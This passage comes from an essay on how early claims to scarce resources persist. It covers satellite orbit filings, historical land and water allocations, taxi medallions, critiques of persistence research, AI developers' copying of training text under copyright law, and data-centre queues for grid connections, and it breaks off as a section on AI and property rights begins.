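| 14 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The remaining 3,000 satellites keep their original priority, so the operator is still ahead of everyone who filed later.

This penalty does little to discourage exaggerated filings. Suppose one operator files for 10,000 satellites, another files for 100,000, and each has 1,000 in orbit after nine years. The first has met its milestone and keeps its 10,000. The second has missed its milestone and is cut to ten times the number it has in orbit, which is also 10,000. It has lost nothing by asking for more, apart from some fees and extra negotiations, and later applicants have had to plan around its 100,000 satellites for nine years.

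### Filings for hundreds of thousands of satellites

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for two constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with 96,714 satellites each. CGTN (2026) calls them the largest constellation filings on record. A newly registered national research institute for radio spectrum is responsible for both. China had already filed for two broadband constellations, Guowang with 12,992 satellites and Qianfan with more than 15,000, according to *China wants 200,000 satellites* (Forrester, 2026).

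By June 2026 China's low-orbit filings covered about 244,000 satellites, while it had 1,300 to 1,900 in orbit. TechNews' *申報 24.4 萬顆衛星、在軌僅千餘顆，中國遭批頻譜囤積* (2026) reports that critics accused China of hoarding spectrum. The head of Qianfan, which had only about 200 satellites in orbit, called orbits and frequencies "non-renewable", according to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026).

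To keep all of CTC-1, China will need about 9,700 of its satellites in orbit by the end of 2034, at least five times the number of Chinese satellites flying in mid-2026. If it has only 1,000 in orbit by then, it will still keep priority for 10,000.

American companies have also asked for very large numbers of satellites, though their applications to the FCC are separate from ITU filings. Blue Origin has applied for about 51,000. In January 2026 the FCC allowed SpaceX another 7,500 satellites for its Starlink internet service, bringing the second generation to 15,000, and put off a decision on the rest of the request (FCC, 2026). SpaceX then asked in July for a third generation of 100,000, as Jewett (2026) reports in *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*. Smaller programmes are filing too, including Russia's, which submitted plans to the ITU in November for 374 satellites,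 according to Telecompaper's *Russia submits filing to ITU for Rassvet-4 constellation of 374 satellites*.

### A million data centres in orbit

SpaceX's largest request was for Starmind, a constellation of up to one million satellites that would run AI computations on solar power. When SpaceX applied in January 2026, about 16,910 satellites were in orbit, according to a European Space Agency count cited in Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). The FCC approved the request on November 25.

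SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive its deployment deadlines and the bond that operators forfeit if they fail to build, according to Finviz's *FCC invites Elon Musk's SpaceX to comment on orbital datacenter plan*. The FCC did set deadlines, but they are more generous than its long-standing rule for constellations, which required half the satellites within six years and all within nine. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the new deadlines as one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

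To meet even these deadlines, SpaceX would have to launch about 11,000 satellites a year until 2035, roughly as many as it has in orbit today. It would then need to launch about 133,000 a year until 2038 and 250,000 a year until 2040, not counting replacements. The company has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be commercially viable, as Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026) notes.

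The approval gives SpaceX very weak radio rights. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that the satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use radio only for backup and emergencies. SpaceX cannot demand protection from interference, and it must stop any transmission that causes documented harm. SpaceX had asked for frequencies without this protection, as the FCC (2026) said in its February notice.

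Weak radio rights may not matter much to a company that relies on lasers. The ITU allocates radio frequencies up to 3,000 gigahertz, and laser light is far above that. Its filing system was designed when a satellite without a protected frequency was nearly useless. No international body assigns physical room in low orbit, so a company that fills a band of altitudes with satellites makes it riskier and more expensive for others to operate there, even if it has no legal priority. Filling a band this way is more like the Australian squatters' occupation of pasture than like holding a place in the ITU's queue.

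The satellite operators Amazon Leo and Viasat opposed the application, and objections in the proceeding included the risk of collisions and debris as well as interference. The Secure World Foundation, a space-policy organisation, wanted regulators to study the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The American Astronomical Society said the decision would undermine decades of federal investment in telescopes. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

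Other companies could still follow. Marcia Smith reports that Secure World lists nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American, but the FCC has so far approved only SpaceX's application.

### What the deadlines and reservations have limited

Because of the seven-year deadline, a government cannot keep a new first-come filing indefinitely without a satellite, whereas Georgia's lottery winners could hold land without ever visiting it. But the government can still make later applicants work around its filing for several years, at little cost to itself.

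The milestones are harder to judge because the largest filings are so recent. CTC-1, for example, does not have to meet its 10 percent milestone until the end of 2034. In an early decision in 2023, the ITU's regulations board waived that milestone for Rivada, which had launched none of its roughly 600 planned satellites. If the board is as lenient with much larger constellations, the deadlines will be weaker than they appear.

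Deadlines also don't limit an early claimant that can launch quickly. SpaceX already operates more than half of all satellites in orbit, and a rule that rewards deployment helps the company with the cheapest rockets. Such a rule could encourage operators to launch before they have customers, as free land encouraged homesteaders to settle before a farm could make a profit.

The national reservations have preserved legal rights to the geostationary orbit for countries that came late to it, but they have done much less to help those countries put satellites there. Low orbit has no equivalent national reservations. Competition from low-orbit internet services has probably reduced the value of early geostationary claims more than the reservations have, although ITU rules still require the new constellations to limit their combined interference with geostationary networks.

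### The 2027 conference

Governments will next revise the radio rules at the World Radiocommunication Conference in Shanghai in 2027. Topics under study for the conference include equitable access to certain satellite frequencies, direct links between satellites and mobile phones, unauthorised ground terminals, and interference with radio astronomy.

The study of equitable access is the most relevant to entrenchment. It covers higher frequencies, roughly 37 to 51 gigahertz, that satellite operators have used less than the older bands. Reserving some of these frequencies now would be easier than taking them back from operating networks later, but the geostationary plans suggest that countries would also need money or partners to use them.

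Countries have begun a similar race for frequencies around the Moon. Ten had already filed for lunar networks by November 2026, when ITU members passed their first resolution on frequencies for lunar exploration, according to 中华网's *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026).

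## What made early claims last and what wore them down

Most founding allocations had several effects that faded at different speeds, so each row of this table follows just one.

| Case | Method | What lasted | How long | What weakened or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English enclosure, mostly from the 1750s | Act of Parliament | Private ownership of former commons | To the present | Public rights to walk on some of the land |
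| Haciendas in southern Peru, 1600s | Crown land sales | Concentrated ownership | About 300 years | Land reform from 1969 |
| Bengal zamindars, 1793 | Grant to existing tax collectors | Landlords' legal rights | About 160 years | Abolition in the 1950s |
| Australian squatters, 1830s | First possession, legalised later | Large holdings | At least 50 years | Sales to small farmers, with limited success |
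| Georgia lottery land, 1805–33 | Random draw | Farm sizes set by the survey | About 150 years | Land trading and division among tenants |
| Georgia lottery winners, 1832 | Random draw | The winner's extra wealth | At least 18 years, but undetectable in sons | Unclear; the Civil War may have contributed |
| Railroad grants, from 1862 | Grant of alternate square miles | Lower investment and land values than on homesteads next door | 23 to 64 percent of the gap remained after about a century | Resale and new investment |
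| Kansas homesteads, 1860s | First come, first served, with five years' residence | Lower house values than where settlers had paid | At least until 1990 | Nothing clear |
| Western water, from the 1850s | First possession | Priority dates | Over 150 years so far | Tribal rights, purchases and negotiated cuts |
| Hardrock mining, 1872 | First possession | Freedom from federal royalties | Over 150 years so far | Nothing yet, though oil, gas and coal moved to leases in 1920 |
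| Broadcast licences, 1927 | Free licences | Renewal without bidding | Nearly 100 years so far | Voluntary buyouts in 2016–17 |
| Geostationary orbit | First to file | Priority over later networks | Several satellites in a row | Deadlines and competition from low orbit |
| Open cattle range, 1870s | First possession by custom | Ranchers' exclusive grazing | About 20 years | Homesteaders and federal officials |

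Legal rules and rankings have lasted best. Family fortunes look more fragile, but only the Georgia and Oklahoma studies followed families closely.

### The transitional gains trap

An early claimant who sells collects the gain from claiming early in the sale price, and the buyer pays full price for the benefits that remain. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, used this to explain why many government programmes seem to do so little for the industries they protect. The first holders have already taken the gain, and the people now in the industry earn only a normal return. They would still lose a great deal if the programme ended, because they paid full price for its benefits.

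Suppose a city gives away 1,000 taxi licences and then stops issuing them. Because taxis are scarce, each licence earns its holder $10,000 a year more than the same work would earn without the limit. At 5 percent interest, a licence sells for $200,000. The first holders sell and retire. A buyer who borrows the $200,000 pays $10,000 a year in interest, so she ends up with an ordinary driver's income.

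If the city then lifts the limit, her licence is worth nothing and she still owes $200,000, while the man who got the licence for free loses nothing.

Suppose passengers would gain $12,000 a year for each licence abolished, because fares would fall and people would take trips they now skip. At the same interest rate, that is worth $240 million in total, while the owners would lose $200 million. But in a city of a million people, each resident would gain only $240 while each owner would lose $200,000, so the owners would probably be more likely to turn up at the council meeting. The city could buy the licences back and leave residents $40 million better off, though they would be paying for a privilege the city had given away.

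Carden and Moore (2025), in *The transitional gains trap*, use that idea to explain why holders fight for privileges that now bring them only a competitive return. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) called the harm from restrictive licensing "usually irreversible".

New York's taxi licences, known as medallions, fit the theory only partly. According to the Manhattan Institute, one sold for $1.26 million near the peak, and prices rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013. That is roughly 9 percent a year, faster than the Dow Jones share index, so many later buyers made far more than a normal return. People who bought near the peak did worse. Uber was able to enter the market while the limit on medallions was still in place. After Uber and similar companies arrived, according to Living Economics, the medallion market nearly collapsed in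 major American cities, and lenders foreclosed on loans that exceeded the value of the medallions.

Congress faced the same problem after Georgia's land fraud of 1795, and ended up compensating people who had bought from the original companies.

### Political power, scattered owners and sunk investment

Owners can also use what they gain to protect their claims. English landowners had votes in proportion to the value of their land, and Australian squatters turned illegal occupation into leases. But wealth from land does not always bring political power. In the Nebraska records, owners of railroad squares were slightly less likely than their neighbours to run for office.

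Ranchers on the American cattle range lost their early claims. Libecap reports that a ranch commonly needed 10,000 acres or more, but no federal law let a rancher claim that much, so in the 1870s ranchers divided the grassland among themselves by custom. A man who had found water and stocked the range could expect other ranchers to stay off it. Ranchers fenced at least 9 million acres, according to Libecap, but then homesteaders began staking plots in the middle of the range, and federal officials removed the fences. Australia's squatters had claimed land in much the same way but kept most of it. The main difference is probably that the squatters had leases before small farmers won the right to select land, whereas American homesteaders already had a legal right to claim 160 acres when the ranchers arrived.

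Some allocations last because no single owner can undo them. Suppose a buyer needs ten adjoining plots, and each owner is 90 percent likely to accept a fair price. If the owners decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is 35 percent. With 50 owners, it is about half a percent. Georgia's farmers faced this problem with the surveyors' grid, as did phone companies buying licences from scattered lottery winners.

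People also build things that depend on a right, which gives more people a reason to keep it. Between 1905 and 1935, Los Angeles bought the water rights of farmers in the Owens Valley, and it built a 250-mile aqueduct that at times supplied as much as 80 percent of the city's water. The purchases gave a large city a stake in the farmers' old priority dates.

Sunk investment can hold towns in place for centuries. According to *Persistence* (Voth, 2020), a survey of research on long-run effects, Britain's Roman towns collapsed after the empire fell. When new towns grew there in the Middle Ages, they were more often on coasts and rivers, where trade was easier. French towns never disappeared, so many stayed on worse sites because nobody paid the one-off cost of moving.

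### Testing Libecap's claim

Libecap argues that a faulty first allocation is very hard to repair politically. Coase emphasised the cost of private bargains, and Libecap adds the cost of political ones. People resist a new rule, or demand payment for supporting it, because it can shift a lot of wealth and they are unsure who will lose how much. Governments therefore tend to act late, when the damage is too obvious to dispute and much of the resource's value is lost.

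The 160-acre homestead is the best evidence for this. In 1878 John Wesley Powell, who had surveyed the dry West for the government, recommended pasture homesteads 16 times as large, but two bills to create them failed. Timber companies could not legally claim enough forest either, so they used fraud. In 1883 the California Redwood Company acquired 57,000 acres by hiring 400 people, through agents, to claim plots and sign them over. Timber companies paid $1,120 for each 160-acre plot, including $670 to $870 for the fraud.

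Congress raised the homestead limits too little and too late for much of the dry West, and farm sizes adjusted mainly through failure and sale. In three Montana counties, the number of farms fell by 43 percent between 1916 and 1930, and the average farm doubled in size. Across the Great Plains, the adjustment took more than 60 years. Homesteaders had few other ways to earn a living, so many kept their farms until they retired or died.

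Other cases count against at least the strongest form of the claim. Congress blocked ownership of radio frequencies within months of the *Oak Leaves* ruling, before stations had much time to rely on it. Peru dissolved its haciendas and Indian states abolished the zamindars' rights, both after large political changes. The FCC recovered television channels by paying the stations that gave them up. When Congress introduced leases for oil and auctions for phone licences, it changed the terms mainly for newcomers.

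So governments can repair a first allocation, but they have usually had to act early, pay the holders, exempt them or overpower them. Those conditions are still fairly demanding, which supports a weaker version of Libecap's claim.

"Faulty" is also Libecap's judgement. He sees most of the remaining federal forest and range as a leftover of bad land policy, but people who hike there may disagree. Small homesteads also did better than large tenanted properties on the farmland that Smith studied. The 160-acre limit was probably a good rule for much of the land that could grow crops, although it was a bad one for dry pasture.

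### What wears a claim down

**Sale** spreads ownership only when the buyers own less than the sellers. According to Maryland Today's account of Smith's study, ownership of railroad land slowly became less concentrated in some places. On the dry Plains, sales made farms larger. In either case, the seller's family keeps the money from the sale.

**Division among heirs** wears down a fortune only if the fortune grows too slowly to offset the split. Suppose it grows by 3 percent a year after the family's spending, and three children share it equally after 30 years. It has grown 2.4-fold, so each child receives about four fifths of what the parent started with. At 4 percent, each child receives about 8 percent more than the parent started with. A family that leaves everything to one child avoids the split.

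**Taxation** can take back part of what early claimants gained, but a new tax on land falls on whoever owns the land when the tax is announced. A field that earns $100 a year is worth $2,000 at 5 percent interest. If the state announces a permanent annual tax of 1 percent of the field's value, the field's price drops to about $1,667. The present owner bears that loss even if she paid $2,000 the week before, so a land tax can meet the same resistance as abolishing a taxi licence.

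Property taxes may also affect who holds the land. Gaffney (1992), in *Rising Inequality and Falling Property Tax Rates*, found that lower farm taxes were associated with larger farms and a less equal distribution of farm sizes, over time and between states. The average American rate fell from 1.32 percent in 1930 to 0.77 percent in 1945. Machinery also made larger farms practical in the twentieth century, so the tax cuts may explain only part of the change.

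**Loss through non-use** removes idle claims without buying them out. Western states apply it to water, and the ITU applies a version to satellite filings. But any rule that ties a claim to use can encourage waste. On the cattle range, where ranchers without title could hold land only by grazing it, one observer wrote that a rancher's "only protection" was to keep the range "eaten to the ground".

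**Reform** is the fastest of these forces, as Peru showed, and the hardest to predict.

**Growth** can make an old claim matter less without taking anything from its owner. Suppose a group of estates makes up 10 percent of a country's wealth and keeps its value while all other wealth grows by 2 percent a year. After a century, the estates make up about 1.5 percent. This happens only if demand for the asset lags behind the rest of the economy. Cheap imported grain lowered English farm rents, whereas mobile phones made previously allocated radio frequencies far more valuable. Advanced AI could make existing claims matter either more or less.

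### Turning a percentage into a half-life

Persistence figures taken over different periods are hard to compare. One way round this is to calculate a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half if it fades by the same proportion every year. After *t* years, the share remaining is one half raised to the power of *t* divided by the half-life. Rearranging gives:

half-life = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ share remaining)

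Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

The gaps Smith reports between railroad squares and homestead squares are now 23 to 64 percent of their earlier size, depending on the measure. Over 100 years, that implies a half-life of about 47 years (69.3 ÷ 1.47) if 23 percent of the gap remains, or about 155 years (69.3 ÷ 0.446) if 64 percent remains.

The 100 years is rounded. The early measurements in Smith's 2020 draft come mostly from 1900, 1912 and 1940, and the modern ones from 2000 and later. The percentages compare today's gaps with those of the early twentieth century, and nobody measured the gaps in the 1860s, so it would be a mistake to use the 150 years since the grants began. In one Nebraska county, about 70 percent of the 1912 gap in investment has disappeared, which gives a half-life of about 60 years.

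The formula also assumes steady decline, which several cases did not show. In Georgia, the effect of lot size on farm size barely changed until 1880, then halved in 20 years. In Peru, the difference in how many people lived on haciendas fell slowly enough between 1845 and 1940 to suggest a half-life of roughly 125 years. Someone using that half-life in 1940 would have predicted that about three quarters of the remaining gap would survive until 1994, but the land reform had dissolved the haciendas by then. The formula is no use for the Kansas boundary that Mattheis and Raz studied, where a gap almost closed and then widened again.

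A half-life is therefore a reasonable summary of what has happened, but a poor guide to when an effect will end.

### Why the record may exaggerate persistence

Historians are more likely to study claims that lasted. Suppose 1,000 early claims each had an even chance of disappearing every 30 years. About 31 would still exist after 150 years, and someone who studied only those 31 would think early claims were nearly permanent. Claims that failed help correct this bias, such as the ranchers' claim to the range and the equatorial countries' claim to the orbit above them, which other governments never accepted. There must be many more that left few records.

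Studies that compare places also have a statistical problem, because neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose a researcher compares 50 northern districts that had an old land grant with 50 southern districts that did not. If the north is richer for some other reason, all 50 northern districts will look like evidence that the grants mattered, even though the researcher has far fewer than 100 independent observations.

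The economist Morgan Kelly has taken this criticism furthest. Kelly (2020), in *Understanding Persistence*, applied three checks for regional trends to 25 published studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, then showed how easily false results arise by scattering 250 imaginary towns across a map and giving each town two unrelated values, each of which tended to be similar in nearby towns. With no correction for this similarity, 38 percent of trials produced a statistically significant link between the two values, when only about 5 percent should have.

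Conley and Kelly also re-examined 30 published studies. They removed broad regional patterns, and in most cases treated each map as a few large blocks instead of many separate places. Only two studies still had a statistically significant effect at the usual 5 percent level.

One of the 30 was Dell's study of the mita. In the original regression, a result as strong as Dell's had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising if the mita had no effect. Adding a simple control for latitude and longitude raised that chance to about 1 in 3. Conley and Kelly tested only one leading regression from each study, which in Dell's case had 1,477 observations, so their test does not cover Dell's separate data on children's heights.

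Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that history had no effect. The data may be too weak to tell. With four large blocks, their method also requires an estimate to be at least 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, compared with about twice under the usual test.

Voth questions the critiques and concludes that persistence is real, but concedes that researchers often credit the wrong cause or try many comparisons until one shows an effect. One of the better safeguards in the survey is to follow people who have moved. Africans whose ancestral areas had suffered heavily from slave raiding were less trusting even after moving away, which local geography cannot easily explain. Studies of founding allocations can do the same by following families instead of districts, as the Georgia study did.

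The criticism is most serious for comparisons between districts, such as those in Peru, India and Australia. It does not affect the table's rows on legal rules, because facts such as the 1901 date of most of Imperial's water right do not depend on regressions. It is less serious for the Georgia draw, which was random, and for the railroad squares, which alternated with homestead squares every mile, so a regional trend would affect both kinds almost equally. Smith's main estimates also allow for similarities between places up to 100 miles apart. But some of the early measurements cover only one county, so the starting point for the half-lives is less certain than the present-day gap.

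## Online text and power-grid connections claimed for AI

AI developers need text to train their models and electricity to run them. They have been claiming both while courts and regulators are still deciding who should get what, so the first allocation of each is still under way. Developers mostly took the text without asking, but for electricity they have to join a queue whose rules keep changing.

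### Copying before the law was clear

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including books, articles, websites and transcripts of online videos. Much of it was under copyright, but the law did not say whether developers could copy it to train a model, because few people had thought it valuable for that purpose. Developers copied it anyway. *Growth at the Resource Frontier* (Beraja and Yuchtman, 2026) describes this as a calculated gamble that courts and regulators would later accept the copying.

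They argue that innovators often make this gamble when an invention gives value to something people had overlooked. In Pennsylvania in the 1860s, drillers pumped oil from under their neighbours' land. American courts came to accept this under the "rule of capture", by which oil belongs to whoever brings it up through a well on their own land. In the 2000s, Google and Facebook used records of people's clicks and searches to target advertisements, without paying for the data. Facebook later paid a $5 billion fine over privacy violations, and European law gave people more control over their data, but both companies still earn enormous sums from that data.

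Those who take a resource first sometimes lose it later. In the 1880s electric companies hung wires over the streets of New York, and in 1889 a court allowed the city to cut down the dangerous ones. Workers removed thousands of feet of wire that year, and electric lighting declined for a while. When a resource clearly has an owner, the innovator usually has to buy it. DuPont found that it could make plastics from refinery waste. The waste had no market price, but it belonged to the oil companies, so DuPont had to make deals with them.

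Beraja and Yuchtman find that courts and regulators often validated the taking in the prominent cases they chose. In their count of articles in ten leading American law reviews, disputes over newly valuable resources were mostly about land and minerals around 1900, then increasingly about airwaves and airspace, and since the 1990s about data. The count supports the claim that new resources bring conflict, but neither it nor the chosen cases can show how often takers win. In an earlier chapter in *Generalized Disruption* (2025), Beraja and Yuchtman expect similar disputes over city airspace for drones and genetic material for medicine.

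### Why taking can pay even at poor odds

In Beraja and Yuchtman's model, an innovator who discovers a use for a resource can either buy it at a competitive price or take it and wait for a challenge. Taking it is attractive because the innovator uses it for free until someone objects, and may win the dispute.

Suppose a company finds a resource worth $100 million and takes it without paying for it. A challenge will come after five years on average, and the company has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it loses, it must hand over the resource and pay a penalty equal to the resource's value, for a total cost of $200 million. At a 10 percent discount rate, and allowing for the uncertain date of the challenge, that cost is about $133 million in today's money. With a 50 percent chance of losing, the expected cost is about $67 million, so the company can expect to gain about $33 million by taking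 the resource. Buying it at full price would bring no net gain. On these numbers, buying is the better choice only if the company's chance of winning is below 25 percent.

The expected gain also gives people a reason to innovate. In most economic models of growth, inventors need some monopoly profit from their products, but in this one the hope of keeping a newly valuable resource can be enough. The model does not imply that weak property rights are good for growth in general, because an innovator gains little from winning a resource if somebody else can then take it away.

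Beraja and Yuchtman estimate that free user data accounts for more than two thirds of operating earnings in digital advertising. Targeted ads cost about 50 percent more than others and make up 74 percent of all ads, so the extra charge for targeting is about 27 percent of revenue. Dividing this by a profit margin of 40 percent gives just over two thirds. This seems too high as an estimate of what the companies gained by taking the data, because it attributes the whole price premium to the data and none to the software that makes the data useful. Users also got free search and social networks in exchange. The paper has no comparable estimate for AI training.

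The model also assumes that the resource already exists. This fits oil better than text, which people have to write. Beraja and Yuchtman acknowledge that creators bear the cost of producing text, so letting innovators take everything could leave them less to take later.

### What American courts have said

Developers mainly rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

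Developers argue that training is fair use because they copy a novel to learn patterns of language, not to sell it, and copyright protects an author's expression but not facts, ideas or style. They can also point to a 2015 ruling in which a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books to build a search tool that showed only short extracts. Developers add that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, which is Coase's problem of bargaining costs.

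Copyright owners reply that a search tool sends readers to books, while a chatbot can replace the books. They also point out that publishers now sell licences for AI training, so free copying costs them income.

Trial judges reached different conclusions in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February), the judge rejected fair use for a company that had copied legal summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The tool did not generate text, so the case is an imperfect guide to chatbots.
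- In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June), the judge called training on books "exceedingly transformative" and ruled it fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta* (June), Meta won because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. The judge thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because models could flood the market with competing works.

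Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It could have owed $72 billion at the legal maximum of $150,000 a book for deliberate infringement. The company had to destroy the pirated files, and the settlement covered only past conduct.

In July 2026 Beraja and Yuchtman reported that the cases against OpenAI were still unsettled. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and Encyclopaedia Britannica.

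### Do the early copiers keep an advantage?

Early copying gives a developer an advantage only if its rivals cannot copy the same text on similar terms. If courts treat all training as fair use, newcomers can copy too. If courts require everyone to pay, including for past copying, the early copiers may owe large sums. Early copiers would gain most if they could keep what they had learned from free text while newcomers had to buy licences, a form of grandfathering.

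For books, the advantage may be small. In 2023, according to Beraja and Yuchtman, Meta discussed acquiring books for training at $10 each. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI licence, with the same amount going to the publisher. At $5,000 a book, licensing 480,000 books would cost $2.4 billion. But under the *Bartz* ruling, a newcomer could buy printed copies and scan them. At $20 each, the same number of books would cost less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning.

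Websites have become harder to copy because many now block AI companies' software or charge for access. Early developers copied Reddit's discussions for free, but Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay about $60 million a year for them. A company that kept its old copies has text that a newcomer might need to buy. However, old text is less useful for answering questions about recent events, and the early copiers also have to pay for new material.

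The early copiers' more valuable advantage is probably the time and money they gained. They built products and attracted investors while the text was free, and can now afford licences and settlements. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which a small newcomer could not have paid, was less than 1 percent of the company's $183 billion valuation that month.

The closest historical case to developers copying online text is probably the Australian squatters, who took pasture without permission and became too important to the economy for the government to remove easily. But a squatter's sheep ate the grass and kept other people's sheep off it, while a book copied by one developer is still there for others to copy. Authors stand to lose income from licences they could have sold or from readers who ask a chatbot instead.

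### The queue for electricity

A connection to the power grid cannot be copied. If a line has room for only one more large data centre and two companies want to connect, one must wait until somebody builds more capacity.

Before a large user connects to the grid, engineers study whether nearby lines and equipment can carry the extra load and what upgrades it would require. Grid operators and utilities traditionally did these studies one at a time, roughly in the order requests arrived. Applicants waiting for a study or a connection form the queue.

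The Texas queue for large grid connections grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 it had reached about 474 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive, with data centres making up roughly 90 percent. The most electricity Texas has ever used at one time is 85.5 gigawatts.

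Most of these projects are at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives this breakdown for April 2026:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on but not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

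If applying costs little, a first-come queue encourages companies to apply early and in several places. Suppose ten developers each want to build one 1-gigawatt data centre but don't know where power will be available first. Each might apply at five sites and later drop four. The queue would then contain 50 gigawatts of requests, although the developers intend to build only 10.

The extra requests slow down everyone else. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, explains that each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, so engineers had to repeat those studies. Paper satellites delayed real ones at the ITU in much the same way. Speculative requests also make it harder to forecast how much power a region will need. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT says its demand forecasts are wrong because of the influx of data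 centres.

### Serving the projects that are ready

American regulators first changed the rules for power plants, which have their own queue. PJM (2025), which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, says federal regulators accepted its reforms in November 2022. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order No. 2023, which required transmission providers across the country to move from "first come, first served" to "first ready, first served". Engineers now study proposed power plants in groups. Developers must show that they control their sites and pay larger deposits, and they face penalties if they drop out.

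Texas is trying something similar for large electricity users. In June 2026 it approved a plan called Batch Zero, under which ERCOT will study sites of at least 75 megawatts as a group. Many projects that had completed earlier studies will keep the capacity they were allotted in those studies. Others only partly through the process may get all, part or none of what they requested. The rest must wait for a later batch. A developer that receives an offer must then post financial security and prove that it controls the site. The deadline for this was originally planned for June 2027.

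This plan combines grandfathering with a test of readiness, but even grandfathered projects could lose their places. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data-centre connections until an audit was complete. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. About 300 data centres were in Batch Zero at the time. Utility Dive reports that another 17 large projects, mostly data centres, needed only permission to switch on but still had to go through the audit. ERCOT aimed to report the results by December 10, and at the start of that month its *Large Load Integration* page showed that it was still verifying projects.

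Texas has also relaxed some requirements. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that in September the state's utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start using power. Both changes make it easier to hold a place without building anything.

Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the other six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC found that the operator's rules appeared inadequate partly because they failed to deter speculative or duplicate requests. It suggested a non-refundable application fee, requirements that get stricter as a project advances, and disclosure of similar requests elsewhere.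 It also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, which protects the companies that made deals early.

The federal rules are still unsettled. In November PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for users that bring their own power supply. RMI notes that interested parties have until mid-December to respond. The June orders do not change the standard national rules, which also cover utilities outside the six regions. But FERC could still write a general rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

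### Who pays for new lines

Utilities generally recover the cost of upgrading the shared network through transmission rates, so other customers can end up paying for lines built for a data centre. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on such lines and expects the data centre to repay it at $20 million a year for 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, $300 million is still unpaid, ignoring interest. Split among a million households, that is $300 each.

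In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed charging large users 100 percent of the cost of the network upgrades they require, according to White & Case. FERC's June orders did not go that far. FERC asked PJM for more information about costs, and for a standard agreement under which the large user's transmission customer, often a utility, would cover the cost of the upgrades. FERC left states to decide how utilities divide the costs among homes and businesses.

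The Texas bill behind the new connection standards requires large users to contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them (Texas Legislature). Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the March draft of those standards, which the commission later softened, as an attempt to avoid building lines that go unused.

PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. In January 2026 the governors of PJM's 13 states called for an auction to secure new power supplies. They wanted suppliers serving new data centres to pay for it if those data centres had neither arranged their own new supply nor agreed to use less when power was short.

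### Seniority on a grid that can grow

PJM also proposed a rule somewhat like western water law. In an emergency, PJM would have cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation before resorting to some of its other measures. POWER Magazine reports that the rule would initially have applied only to large users starting service after June 1, 2027, so older data centres would have been safer from these cuts than newer ones. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

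In Texas, a company can choose a junior position on the grid. It can connect a data centre before all the new lines are ready if it lets ERCOT reduce the data centre's power use when local lines are overloaded. It can also build its own generators and draw less from the grid. A farmer with a junior water right has fewer options because he cannot easily add water to the river.

The main weakness in the comparison with water is that the grid can grow. The Colorado River has been shrinking, but utilities can build lines and power plants, and FERC notes that some technologies can add capacity to existing lines within one to three years. Companies may also avoid the grid by generating power on site or, if SpaceX's plans work, by putting data centres in orbit. An early connection is therefore likely to give its holder a head start of several years, unless local opposition or equipment shortages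 stop the grid from growing.

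## Would early claims last longer in an AI transition?

An early place in the Texas power queue is probably worth a head start of a few years. Some writers expect other early claims, above all shares in the companies that build AI, to last as long as civilisation does. Their argument has three steps:

1. Property rights survive the arrival of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.
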